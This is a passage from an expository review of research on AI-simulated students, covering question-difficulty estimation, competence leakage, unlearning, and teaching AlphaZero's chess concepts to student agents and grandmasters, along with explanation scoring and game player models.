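| All of these | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| Claude Opus 5's direct rating | 0.443 | 0.488 |

Also adding the models' direct ratings raised the PANCE correlation to 0.494. Once the models had compared the questions, having them answer the examination questions added little, and that gain could be due to chance. Even the best correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank.

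A single rating from Opus 5 did as well as the full method, whereas direct estimates failed completely for the mathematics questions. Both the subjects and the models differ, and the most capable model that Acquaye and colleagues asked for a direct estimate was GPT-4o, which is much older than Opus 5. Gemma-3-27B, one of the best models at imitating mathematics students, was the worst of six at judging the difficulty of medical questions, and its successor Gemma 4 was the best. Imitating students' success rates and judging what they will find hard therefore seem to be separate abilities, and the second may be improving faster.

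### Questions that separate strong readers from weak ones

Two questions can be equally hard on average but differ in who gets them right. A question's *discrimination* is the correlation between answering it correctly and doing well on the rest of the test. A high value means strong students tend to get the question right and weak ones to miss it. The chess score $p_{1700} - p_{1500}$ depends on the same kind of difference, so a learner model that gets discrimination wrong will also misjudge what lies just above a player's level.

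*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 793 questions from Cambridge English reading examinations. Each model worked without a role and as a test-taker of low, medium and high proficiency, for a total of 168 configurations. When the models were asked to estimate directly each question's discrimination (how well it separates stronger from weaker students), the typical configuration's estimates correlated at 0.012 with the human figures among questions at the same language level. The best configuration reached 0.172.

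Chen and colleagues then treated each configuration as one examinee and calculated discrimination from the pooled answers, which raised the correlation to 0.231. Reviewing the fifth of questions with the lowest pooled discrimination would catch 41% of the questions that barely separated stronger real readers from weaker ones, about twice as many as reviewing a random fifth.

Nearly all of this came from differences between models. The 42 models without an assigned role reached 0.210 alone, whereas the four configurations of a single model averaged −0.006. Only 8 of the 42 models scored in the right order when told to act as students of low, medium and high ability, and the average gap between the high and low roles was about half a percentage point. Pooling therefore captures real variation in ability between models. An earlier pooling study described by Xiong and colleagues also found a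 modest correlation, 0.348, with the difficulty of questions from a database course.

The problem is clearest in the wrong answers. How often the pool of models chose each wrong option had a correlation of 0.315 with how often people chose it, so the models' choices gave some indication of which wrong answers people find plausible. But the correlation was only 0.086 for whether an option attracted weak readers more than strong ones, so their choices gave almost no indication of which readers would pick it.

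### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe a *competence paradox* that arises when someone asks a broadly capable model to behave like a learner with partial knowledge. The model can't set aside a method it has learned, so its mistakes may be superficial changes to an expert's solution rather than the result of a real gap in knowledge. Fluent, childlike language makes this harder to notice.

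*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that prompts meant to weaken a model lowered its scores but did not make its errors resemble those of learners. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) used item response theory to place models on the same ability scale as real students in different grades. Xiong and colleagues report from that work that some models did not perform better when told to act as pupils in higher grades.

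Yuan and colleagues propose that every simulated student come with an *epistemic state specification*, a statement of what the student knows, what causes its errors and how its knowledge changes. They define five levels of specification. The chess examples here are invented.

| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing definite | "Answer like a beginner" |
| E1 | A fixed set of skills or errors | Can spot forks but not pins |
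| E2 | Knowledge that follows an outside schedule | Has finished lesson 4 of 10 |
| E3 | Stable misconceptions that cause the errors | Believes a rook is always worth more than two minor pieces |
| E4 | A state and changes fitted to data from real learners | Learns pins as fast as players in the records did |

The specification makes claims about a simulated student testable. A student with the E3 belief about rooks should make the corresponding mistake across differently worded questions, and should play normally in positions where the belief is irrelevant. The proposal is theoretical, and the labels record how much a designer has declared. They don't guarantee that the model will behave as specified.

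### Writing out what the student knows

In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to level E1. They used 15 fraction-subtraction questions that 536 middle-school students had answered. Experts had already divided the subject into five skills, such as simplifying fractions and borrowing from a whole number. A student either has or lacks each skill, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible profiles. Each simulated student's prompt described in words what the student could do reliably and what the student couldn't do.

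Eight model configurations each simulated 536 students under three conditions: no profile, profiles drawn at random, and profiles in the proportions estimated from the real students. This table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty for six of the eight.

| Model | No profile | Random profiles | Real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
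| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Without profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different sets of right and wrong answers across all 536 students, and most of its students got everything right. Random profiles raised the number to 133, compared with 267 for the real students. The profiles helped models with reasoning the most, which is the reverse of the pattern in the mathematics classrooms. Stronger models are better at following a precise description of what a student is missing, while a vague instruction to be a weak student may suit weaker models.

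These are the highest correlations in this line of work, but they come from 15 questions in one of the most studied datasets in the field. The "real proportions" came from the same 536 students whose results the simulation was meant to recover, so only the random profiles show what is possible before anyone has taken the test. The list of five skills also provides a lot of information about difficulty, since a question that requires four of them will tend to be harder than one that requires only one, so a simple count of the required skills would be a useful comparison.

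Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier system that gave models an ability level on a numerical testing scale instead of a list of skills. The models needed training to use this number. The match between requested and displayed ability was 0.02 to 0.04 with prompting alone and 0.73 to 0.77 after fine-tuning.

### Competence leakage in conversation

A simulated student is harder to keep in role during a conversation than when it answers 15 questions in one go. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied *competence leakage*, in which a simulated student shows knowledge that its assigned profile lacks. They analysed 3,339 utterances by simulated students in 130 transcripts of practice sessions for teachers.

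One simulated student, Raphael, is assigned the misconception of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 325 − 74 comes out as 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if someone took 30 from 325, Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that the misconception produces. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They distinguish it from metacognition leakage, in which the student becomes aware of an error it is supposed not to notice. In one case, the simulated student volunteered that it had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time.

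| Scenario | Violations of the profile | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, grade 1 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Identifying a substance, grade 5 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The violations make up about 15% of the utterances, but Xu and colleagues chose only transcripts with at least one violation, so this figure doesn't estimate how often leakage happens. Not every violation makes the student too clever. In the adding scenario, leakage of both kinds accounts for at most 44% of the violations, and the rest includes failures to show skills the student was supposed to have.

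Xu and colleagues then replayed teachers' questions that had caused leakage. GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction pupil, broke the profile again 62% of the time when it received the question alone and 70% to 90% of the time when the question came at the end of a conversation. In the science scenario, the rate rose from 22% to between 33% and 47%. More capable models generally leaked less, but high reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 leak slightly more in conversation. An isolated question is therefore too easy a test for a simulated student that will have to respond to an explanation.

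### Hard questions and learnable ones

None of these studies measures learnability. Those of mathematics classes, medical questions, reading and fraction profiles collected answers at a single moment, and in Xu and colleagues' scenarios the pupil was meant not to learn.

Item response theory can measure how much a lesson helps, which a problem's difficulty alone doesn't show. Suppose 27% of club players solve each of two chess puzzles. After a ten-minute lesson on each, 60% solve new puzzles like the first, but still only 27% solve new puzzles like the second. The first lesson has raised the players' effective ability by 1.4 units on the log-odds scale, and the second hasn't raised it at all.

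A simulated student can only help here if its answers change after instruction for the right reasons. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, built a test of this. A student who makes Raphael's mistake on 182 − 125 will answer 63 instead of 57. Targeted feedback explains borrowing. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake that the student didn't make, and generic feedback only tells the student to try again. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after each kind, the *selective flip score* is

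$$F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M+F_G).$$

A student who needs the right explanation scores close to 1, and one who reacts the same way to any correction scores 0. On arithmetic questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B scored 0.01, and all seven models that Do and colleagues tested scored near zero. A simulated student like this would make a useless explanation look almost as effective as a good one.

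The prompts gave each model the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had to infer the misconception. Fuller prompts might have helped. Further training on examples of selective behaviour raised the score by up to 0.56, but another language model wrote those examples, following a rule that students should change their answers only after targeted feedback. Real students sometimes correct a careless slip as soon as they hear it is wrong, and sometimes miss the point of an excellent explanation. The models were therefore trained on Do and colleagues' view of how students should respond, without evidence from real students.

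### StudentSim

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulators of individual students. Few students leave enough data to train a model on their records alone, so the training has two stages. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, first learns from the pooled records of 100 or 200 students in a subject. Yang and colleagues then train a separate copy of that model on the records of each of 60 other students. These were 30 chess players with about 1,000 records each, 15 mathematics students with 153 each and 15 people learning to write English with 73 each.

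Some records contain only a problem and the student's response. Others also contain a tutor's guidance about a wrong response and the correct answer that the guidance points toward. Teachers wrote the guidance for English, and a language model wrote it for chess and mathematics.

Yang and colleagues score two abilities separately. *Behavioural fidelity* measures how well the simulator reproduces the student's own response to a new problem. The measure is move-matching accuracy in chess, the share of matching multiple-choice answers in mathematics and, in English, the similarity between the errors in the simulated and real essays. *Guidance responsiveness* measures how often the simulator changes the wrong response to the correct one after reading the guidance.

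| Subject and score | Simple baseline | GPT-5.4 playing the student | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, fidelity | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| English, fidelity | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics, fidelity | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Chess, guidance | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English, guidance | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, guidance | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The baseline is Maia-2 for chess and the untrained Qwen model for the other subjects. Maia-2 can't read guidance, so its score of 0.27 only shows how often it finds the right move unaided. GPT-5.4 follows advice fairly well but predicts an individual's moves poorly. StudentSim outperforms the baselines and GPT-5.4 on both scores, although its lead over GPT-5.4 in mathematics fidelity is small.

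The fidelity score compares the simulator with what a person did, while the guidance responsiveness score compares it with the correct answer. Nobody checked whether the person would have reached that answer after the same advice, so a simulator that followed every correct hint would score a perfect 1 even if the real student followed only half of them. The 0.91 in chess shows that the simulator can use an explanation, including one that asks leading questions without naming the move, but not that these players learn so readily. Adding misaligned feedback, as Do and colleagues did, would at least show whether the content of the advice matters.

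The guidance test also covers only the problem the tutor has just discussed, so it doesn't measure learning gain, which is improvement on unseen tasks. A player who finds one queen check after a hint may miss the next. Yang and colleagues list acquiring, retaining and forgetting knowledge over many sessions as future work. They have already used a StudentSim simulator to train a chess tutor, which makes any bias in how the simulator responds to advice more serious.

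### Making a model forget and teaching it again

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, rather than only prompting the model to hide it. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, used 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to give plausible wrong answers to some questions while preserving its performance on others. They varied the share of questions to forget from 10% to 50%.

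The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% with the mildest unlearning and below 50% once the share reached 40%. Song and colleagues then retaught the models, either by training them on the forgotten questions and answers or by using explanations from a language model acting as a coach. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, but recovery was less complete after heavier unlearning. In one topic, a model that had forgotten little began to improve within a few rounds of coaching, while models that had forgotten more stayed inaccurate for much longer.

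This design tests how the student changes after instruction, and researchers control how much it knows at the start. It lacks a comparison with people. Song and colleagues state in their abstract that unlearned models are more like novices than prompted models are, but their experiment compares unlearned models with the unmodified model. They leave the comparison with prompting to future work.

There is also reason to doubt that models relearn at a human pace. Training a model to prefer wrong answers may suppress a concept without erasing it, and chess experiments have found that novice behaviour can hide retained knowledge. Teaching would then restore knowledge the model still has, whereas a person new to exception handling has to learn it from scratch. The speed of recovery might still be useful for ranking explanations, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how long a beginner would need.

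### Practice inside a tutoring system

Language models can also improve without any change to their parameters. In the TutorGym exercises, Weitekamp and colleagues had tutoring software mark a model's attempts at each step of a problem, and kept the marked attempts in the text the model read before its next try. They judged the resulting learning curves remarkably similar to those of human students.

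Models and children can produce similar curves for different reasons. These models were trained on a great deal of school mathematics, so some of their early errors may have come from unfamiliarity with what a particular box on the screen required. A child's early errors on the same exercise are more likely to come from not knowing how to add fractions. Testing the models on the same skill in a different interface could separate the two causes, because only the mathematical knowledge would carry over.

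The competence paradox may be weaker for the artifacts that are most interesting to score. If a chess engine has only just found a new way to play a rook endgame, no language model has been trained on descriptions of it, so a simulated club player can't draw on the strategy itself. It can still draw on prerequisites that a real club player may lack. A model trained on many endgame manuals may already associate the position with cutting off the king, and would then need only a few examples to learn the strategy. A club player who has never thought about the king's escape squares would need many more, so a score based on the model would make the strategy look easier to learn than it is.

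## Testing whether a machine's strategy can be taught

In another test, researchers train an AI system, called a *student agent*, on examples of a machine's strategy and check whether it then does better on new examples. The size of the improvement is the strategy's *teachability*. The student only has to lack the strategy at the start and be able to learn, so the test works even for ideas that no human has ever used. The student doesn't have to talk like a person or make a person's mistakes.

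In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network and used student agents to pick out ideas from its chess. They then taught some of those ideas to four of the world's best players and scored the players on a test.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, $v$, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a total that should be high when the concept is present. This simple formula could miss some concepts, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could use similar formulas to predict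 many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

Nobody can label examples of a concept that people don't yet have, so Schut and colleagues relied on AlphaZero's own choices. Its search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If a concept motivates the plan, the preferred line should contain more of it at every step. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of an inferior one. The method looks for the solution to

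$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimizing it sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Setting every weight to zero also satisfies the inequality as printed, so the calculation presumably requires some minimum gap too. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

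Suppose a toy network has three activations. The preferred line gives (3, 1, 4) after one move and (5, 1, 2) after two, while the inferior line gives (2, 1, 4.5) and (3, 2, 2). With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is $v = (1, 0, 0)$. Weighted by $v$, the preferred line scores 3 against 2 after one move and 5 against 3 after two, so the concept is whatever the first activation represents. The layer that Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 activations, so a few inequalities would leave far too many possible answers. They therefore added inferior lines that branch off later in the plan, each of which rules out more candidates.

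The researchers also tried to look where new ideas were likely to be. They used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, because any difference between those versions was learned late in training. They chose which layers to study by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 3% to 5% more independent directions. The board positions did not vary more, so the extra variety seems to come from how the network processes them.

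### Training the student

For each concept, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the concept's inequalities. They randomly divided these into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. They chose the latest version whose first-choice move matched the finished AlphaZero's on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, so the student could play chess but rarely found the moves the concept calls for.

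They then trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities, minimizing

$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the set of probabilities that a network gives to the moves in position $x$. Suppose there are two reasonable moves and the teacher gives them 0.80 and 0.20. A student that gives them 0.10 and 0.90 has a loss of 1.97 bits on that position. Once training has brought the student to 0.60 and 0.40, the loss is 0.13 bits and its first choice is the teacher's. The final score ignores the probabilities and counts only how often the two first choices agree on the unseen test positions.

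A weak player can learn something from almost any of a stronger player's moves, so Schut and colleagues trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. For example, a student's agreement might rise from 15% to 55% with the concept's prototypes and from 15% to 30% with random positions. The choice of examples would then account for 25 points of the 40-point gain.

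In Schut and colleagues' training curves, students that studied prototypes improved much more than students that studied random positions. After 50 passes through a small training set, the prototype group reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of AlphaZero's usual training.

The students that studied prototypes also improved more on random test positions than the students that had trained on random positions. This suggests that prototypes are efficient teaching material, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because the prototypes may be more instructive whatever concept they share. Training a control group on prototypes of a different concept would have shown whether the students' gains depended on the concept.

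### From a thousand candidates to seventeen

The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this figure to the 20% rule for choosing the student, so the step may have removed some concepts because the student already knew too much rather than because it failed to learn.

They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept's weights from a combination of a limited number of patterns from AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of patterns from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error at every number of patterns they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability step and about 17 would pass both.

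The novelty score depends on how AlphaZero represents human games. A concept that every grandmaster knows could still pass as novel if it rarely appeared in the sampled grandmaster games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any new chess idea resembles an older one, such as a sacrifice for long-term compensation.

### Four grandmasters

All four participants held or had once held a world title. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or gave them a description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

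| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 puzzles |

The journal article gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, but its own figure for the gain fits 7 out of 16. So does the 44% reported in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

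In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a black pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

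Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation across concepts gives at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero. But if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

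The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the student agents did. No grandmaster took the second test after studying random AlphaZero games, or after no study at all. The players might have improved because they had warmed up, or because the first round taught them that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think elite players are less susceptible to it, since they routinely look for unobvious moves. Still, a player who went from zero to five correct answers may well have started looking for a different kind of move. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

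The study also did not test the teachability filter, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed it. If their scores had also risen on eight of 13 rejected concepts, the filter would have been discarding useful material without improving the remaining set. Checking this requires people to study both accepted and rejected concepts, as in any full validation of a learner model.

### The student agent and the grandmaster

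The student agent may be a poor guide to what people can learn, even very strong players. Schut and colleagues cautioned in the preprint that teaching an agent may differ from teaching a person.

| | Student agent | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | An earlier stage of the teacher's own training | Human games, books, coaching and work with engines |
| Examples | Many passes through the training set | Four puzzles per concept |
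| Content of each example | The teacher's probability for every move | AlphaZero's preferred line |
| How learning happens | Small changes to the network's weights | A search for an idea that explains the moves |

The student's shared history with the teacher matters most. The student is an earlier version of the teacher's network, so the features it needs may already be half-formed in its later layers. A person has to build them from a different starting point, so the student's success may not show that a person could learn the same strategy.

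In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that the gap could be large. They studied a chess network of a different design, with 270 million parameters, and tested how well they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activations in its layers. Their best method was about 80% to 85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers, where this result suggests there would be the least overlap with how people think.

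The result doesn't prove that the late layers contain alien ideas. These layers prepare the network's output, and may drop a concept that is no longer needed or store it in a form that a simple test misses. The tests were also limited. Lomasov and colleagues had only 1,500 labelled positions of ordinary chess. Their most flexible method should have been able to find the most, but it did worst, which a small dataset would explain. For knight outposts, it scored 62%, compared with 84% for the simplest method.

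In the same paper, Lomasov and colleagues fitted their concept detectors to ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and method, even though a concept such as an outpost is the same in both games. A student agent could likewise learn a concept in a form tied to familiar positions. Schut and colleagues' test set would not reveal this, because it came from the same pool as the training set.

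The student network and the grandmaster learn from different kinds of examples, which could bias the score in either direction. The student sees the teacher's probabilities for all the moves, so it can tell which alternatives were nearly as good. The grandmaster sees a line of play, which shows where the plan leads. An idea that makes sense only ten moves later might therefore be easier for the grandmaster to learn, in which case the filter would wrongly reject some ideas of that kind. The student might find it easier to learn an idea that consists of many small adjustments of judgment, and the filter would then wrongly accept some of those.

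Researchers could in principle make a student agent more like a person by starting from a network such as Maia-3, which has learned to choose moves like players of a given rating, and training it on a handful of prototypes. Its prior knowledge would be closer to a club player's, but it would still use a machine's learning rule.

### Strategies that people pass on to one another

A strategy that one grandmaster learns in a study may be lost when the study ends. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2025) tested whether people would keep a machine's strategy and teach it to others. The experiment had 1,155 participants and, unlike the grandmaster study, a control group.

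Each player made ten moves through a network of linked points, where every link added or subtracted a reward. The obvious approach is to take the best link available, which can earn 200 points on every move, or 2,000 in all. The better approach is to start with three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where links are worth 400, so the best possible total is 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650. A small reinforcement-learning program found this approach in about five minutes of training, but none of the 195 people in the first generation found it.

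Brinkmann and colleagues created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one of them, and watched and copied that player's solutions to four networks. They knew that some of the players might be machines, but not which. Every network was new to them, so copying a particular route did not help them on later networks.

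In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first people to choose whom to learn from chose a machine, and the strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of the 15 populations. In the generation that learned directly from machines, people in the mixed populations earned about 405 more points per network than those in the human-only populations. Three generations later, the advantage was about 229 points.

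The strategy "lasted" only in a fairly weak sense. Brinkmann and colleagues classified a population by its best player in each generation, so a strategy can last even if many people in the population never learn it. When asked how they had played, only about 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations described the strategy.

A strategy that most people fail to learn can survive for many generations, as long as learners can tell whom to copy. As a rough calculation, suppose that anyone who watches a good player has a 40% chance of learning the strategy, and that each of eight newcomers sees five of the previous generation's eight players. If three of those players use the strategy, a newcomer has a 98% chance of seeing at least one of them and a 39% chance of learning it, and the chance that all eight newcomers fail is about 2%. If only one player uses it, a newcomer has a 62.5% chance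 of seeing that player and a 25% chance of learning the strategy, and the chance that all eight fail is 10%.

A learner model of the average person would give such a strategy a low score. If the aim is for a community to retain an idea, it may be better to test whether at least one person in the community can learn it and demonstrate it to the rest.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting adoption of a machine's strategy. People must be unlikely to find the strategy by themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and they must be able to see that it works better. The version published in August 2026, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, calls these dimensions, which fits better because each is a matter of degree. The first two resemble novelty and learnability in Hughes and colleagues' definition of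 open-endedness, which has no counterpart to the third.

A computer simulation suggests that this advantage matters. When simulated people copied the highest scorer they could see, they kept a hard-to-find strategy, and adding machines that discover strategies widened the range they could keep. Adding machines made no difference when people copied someone at random. In an earlier experiment with real people by the same group, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), an algorithm's solutions improved performance only temporarily, and people appeared to copy them less often than equally good human solutions.

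The experiment doesn't show how common such strategies are, because Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that one would exist. In pilot versions, some strategies were so simple that people found them without help, and others needed such long and exact sequences of moves that people couldn't learn them. The researchers found a task between these extremes by testing versions on people, a slow process that a learner model is meant to replace.

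### Counting the cost of thinking

The program in that experiment looked for the highest score and took no account of human limits. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and others have instead built a human limit into the search for the strategy. They treat planning as a series of mental steps, each of which has a cost, and compute the way of planning that gives the best result after subtracting that cost. If $R$ is the reward from the plan a person ends up choosing, $n$ is the number of steps of thought and $\lambda$ is the cost of each step, the computer looks for the planning strategy that maximizes

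$$\mathbb{E}[R - \lambda n].$$

In an invented example, a person must pick one of three routes. Each route has a near reward of +2 or −2 and a far reward of +20 or −20, with the two values equally likely in each case. The person can look at any reward before choosing, but loses one point per look.

| Way of planning | Average reward | Average looks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at near rewards until one is +2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
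| Look at everything | 15.75 | 6 | 9.75 |
| Look at far rewards until one is +20 | 15 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

(In the top and bottom rows, a person who has had two disappointments takes the remaining route without looking.) If looking deducted no points, the best strategy would be to look at everything, as a machine might. Once each look deducts more than about 0.17 points, the best strategy is to look at the far rewards, starting from the end and stopping after finding a good one. A person could also remember this strategy.

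Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a computer tutor that taught people strategies found in this way. Practice with the tutor improved people's decisions more than conventional training did. The benefit carried over to a harder task and was still present in a later test. The study had comparison groups and a test of transfer, so it is better evidence of learning than the grandmaster study, though the strategies were far simpler than AlphaZero's.

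The cost term covers how hard a strategy is to carry out, but not how hard it is to learn. A strategy might need few looks but have so many exceptions that nobody could remember when to apply it. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) addresses this problem separately, with a program that searches for a short decision rule that reproduces most of what a computed strategy does and then turns the rule into a flowchart. People who received the flowcharts planned better in three kinds of problem. The length of the rule serves as a crude learner model, on the assumption that people find short rules easier to follow than long ones.

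Both ideas are easiest to apply when researchers can list the possible mental steps in advance. In the laboratory tasks, people had to click to reveal each reward, so the steps were visible and easy to count. Researchers have no similar list of the steps a chess grandmaster takes when considering a queen sacrifice.

### Scoring explanations with a student model

Student models can also score an explanation of a strategy. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2022), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues consider a teacher model that classifies text, such as film reviews, and an explanation that highlights the words behind each decision. They train one student model to predict the teacher's decisions from examples alone and another from the same examples with highlights. The value of the explanations is

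$$A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}},$$

where each $A$ is the share of new cases in which that student predicts the teacher's decision correctly. If the student without highlights predicts 70% of the teacher's decisions on new reviews and the student with highlights predicts 78%, the explanations are worth eight percentage points. Ai and colleagues' measure for human learners, $E_{ex}$, has the same form.

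The students see highlights during training but not during the test, because otherwise an explanation could score well by revealing the teacher's answer. Suppose a method highlights the first word of every review the teacher labels positive and the last word of every review it labels negative. A student that saw these highlights during the test would predict every decision without having learned anything about reviews.

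Pruthi and colleagues compared many highlighting methods and found that the differences between them stayed moderately to highly consistent when the researchers changed the student's design or how it learned from the highlights. This is encouraging, since a score that depended on one particular student would be little use for predicting how other learners would do. But all the students were neural networks, and consistent results across networks don't establish that the same differences would hold for people. The researchers also built the students to use highlights, whereas a person may ignore a highlighted word or misunderstand why it matters.

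The score rewards predicting the teacher's answers, including its mistakes. If the teacher wrongly treats every review that mentions a sequel as negative, an explanation that scores well helps the student make the same error. An auditor would want this, but it would make a person trying to judge films worse at judging them.

In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained the explanations to raise the student model's score. Student models then predicted the teacher's decisions better than with earlier methods, and the highlights came closer to those people would choose. An explanation can look like a human one and still teach people little, so the next test would be to give one group of people the examples with these highlights and another group the examples alone, then ask both to predict the teacher's decisions on new cases.

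## Predicting how hard generated game content will be

Game companies use automated players on a much larger scale than any of these teaching experiments, and they can check the results against hundreds of thousands of people. They usually want to predict difficulty, meaning how many players will pass a level and how many will give up.

*Procedural content generation* means using an algorithm to create a game's levels, maps or puzzles. Often, the generator proposes a batch of levels, a *player model* tries each one, and a formula turns the results into a score. The generator then keeps the best levels, makes small random changes to them and repeats the test. If the designer wants 40% of attempts to succeed and the model predicts 85%, 45% and 10% for three candidates, the generator keeps the one at 45% and varies it. Designers can also take part in the selection. GamesIndustry.biz's *How King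 is using AI to speed up development* describes a bot that plays Candy Crush levels at King, the game's maker, where designers then choose among the best refined versions.

Player models can represent skill, behaviour or reported experience. A skill model is built to win, and its results indicate how hard a level is even if it plays nothing like a person. A behaviour model imitates people's moves, as Maia does in chess. A model of reported experience predicts what people would say about a game. For example, *MeepleLM* (2026) takes a board game's rulebook and a description of a type of player, then generates that player's review. In *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), three language models play each game through screenshots and then fill in a 24-item questionnaire, which ten people also completed over 100 playthroughs. People can enjoy a level without learning anything from it, so reported experience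 is a poor guide to learnability.

### Racing tracks evolved for one driver

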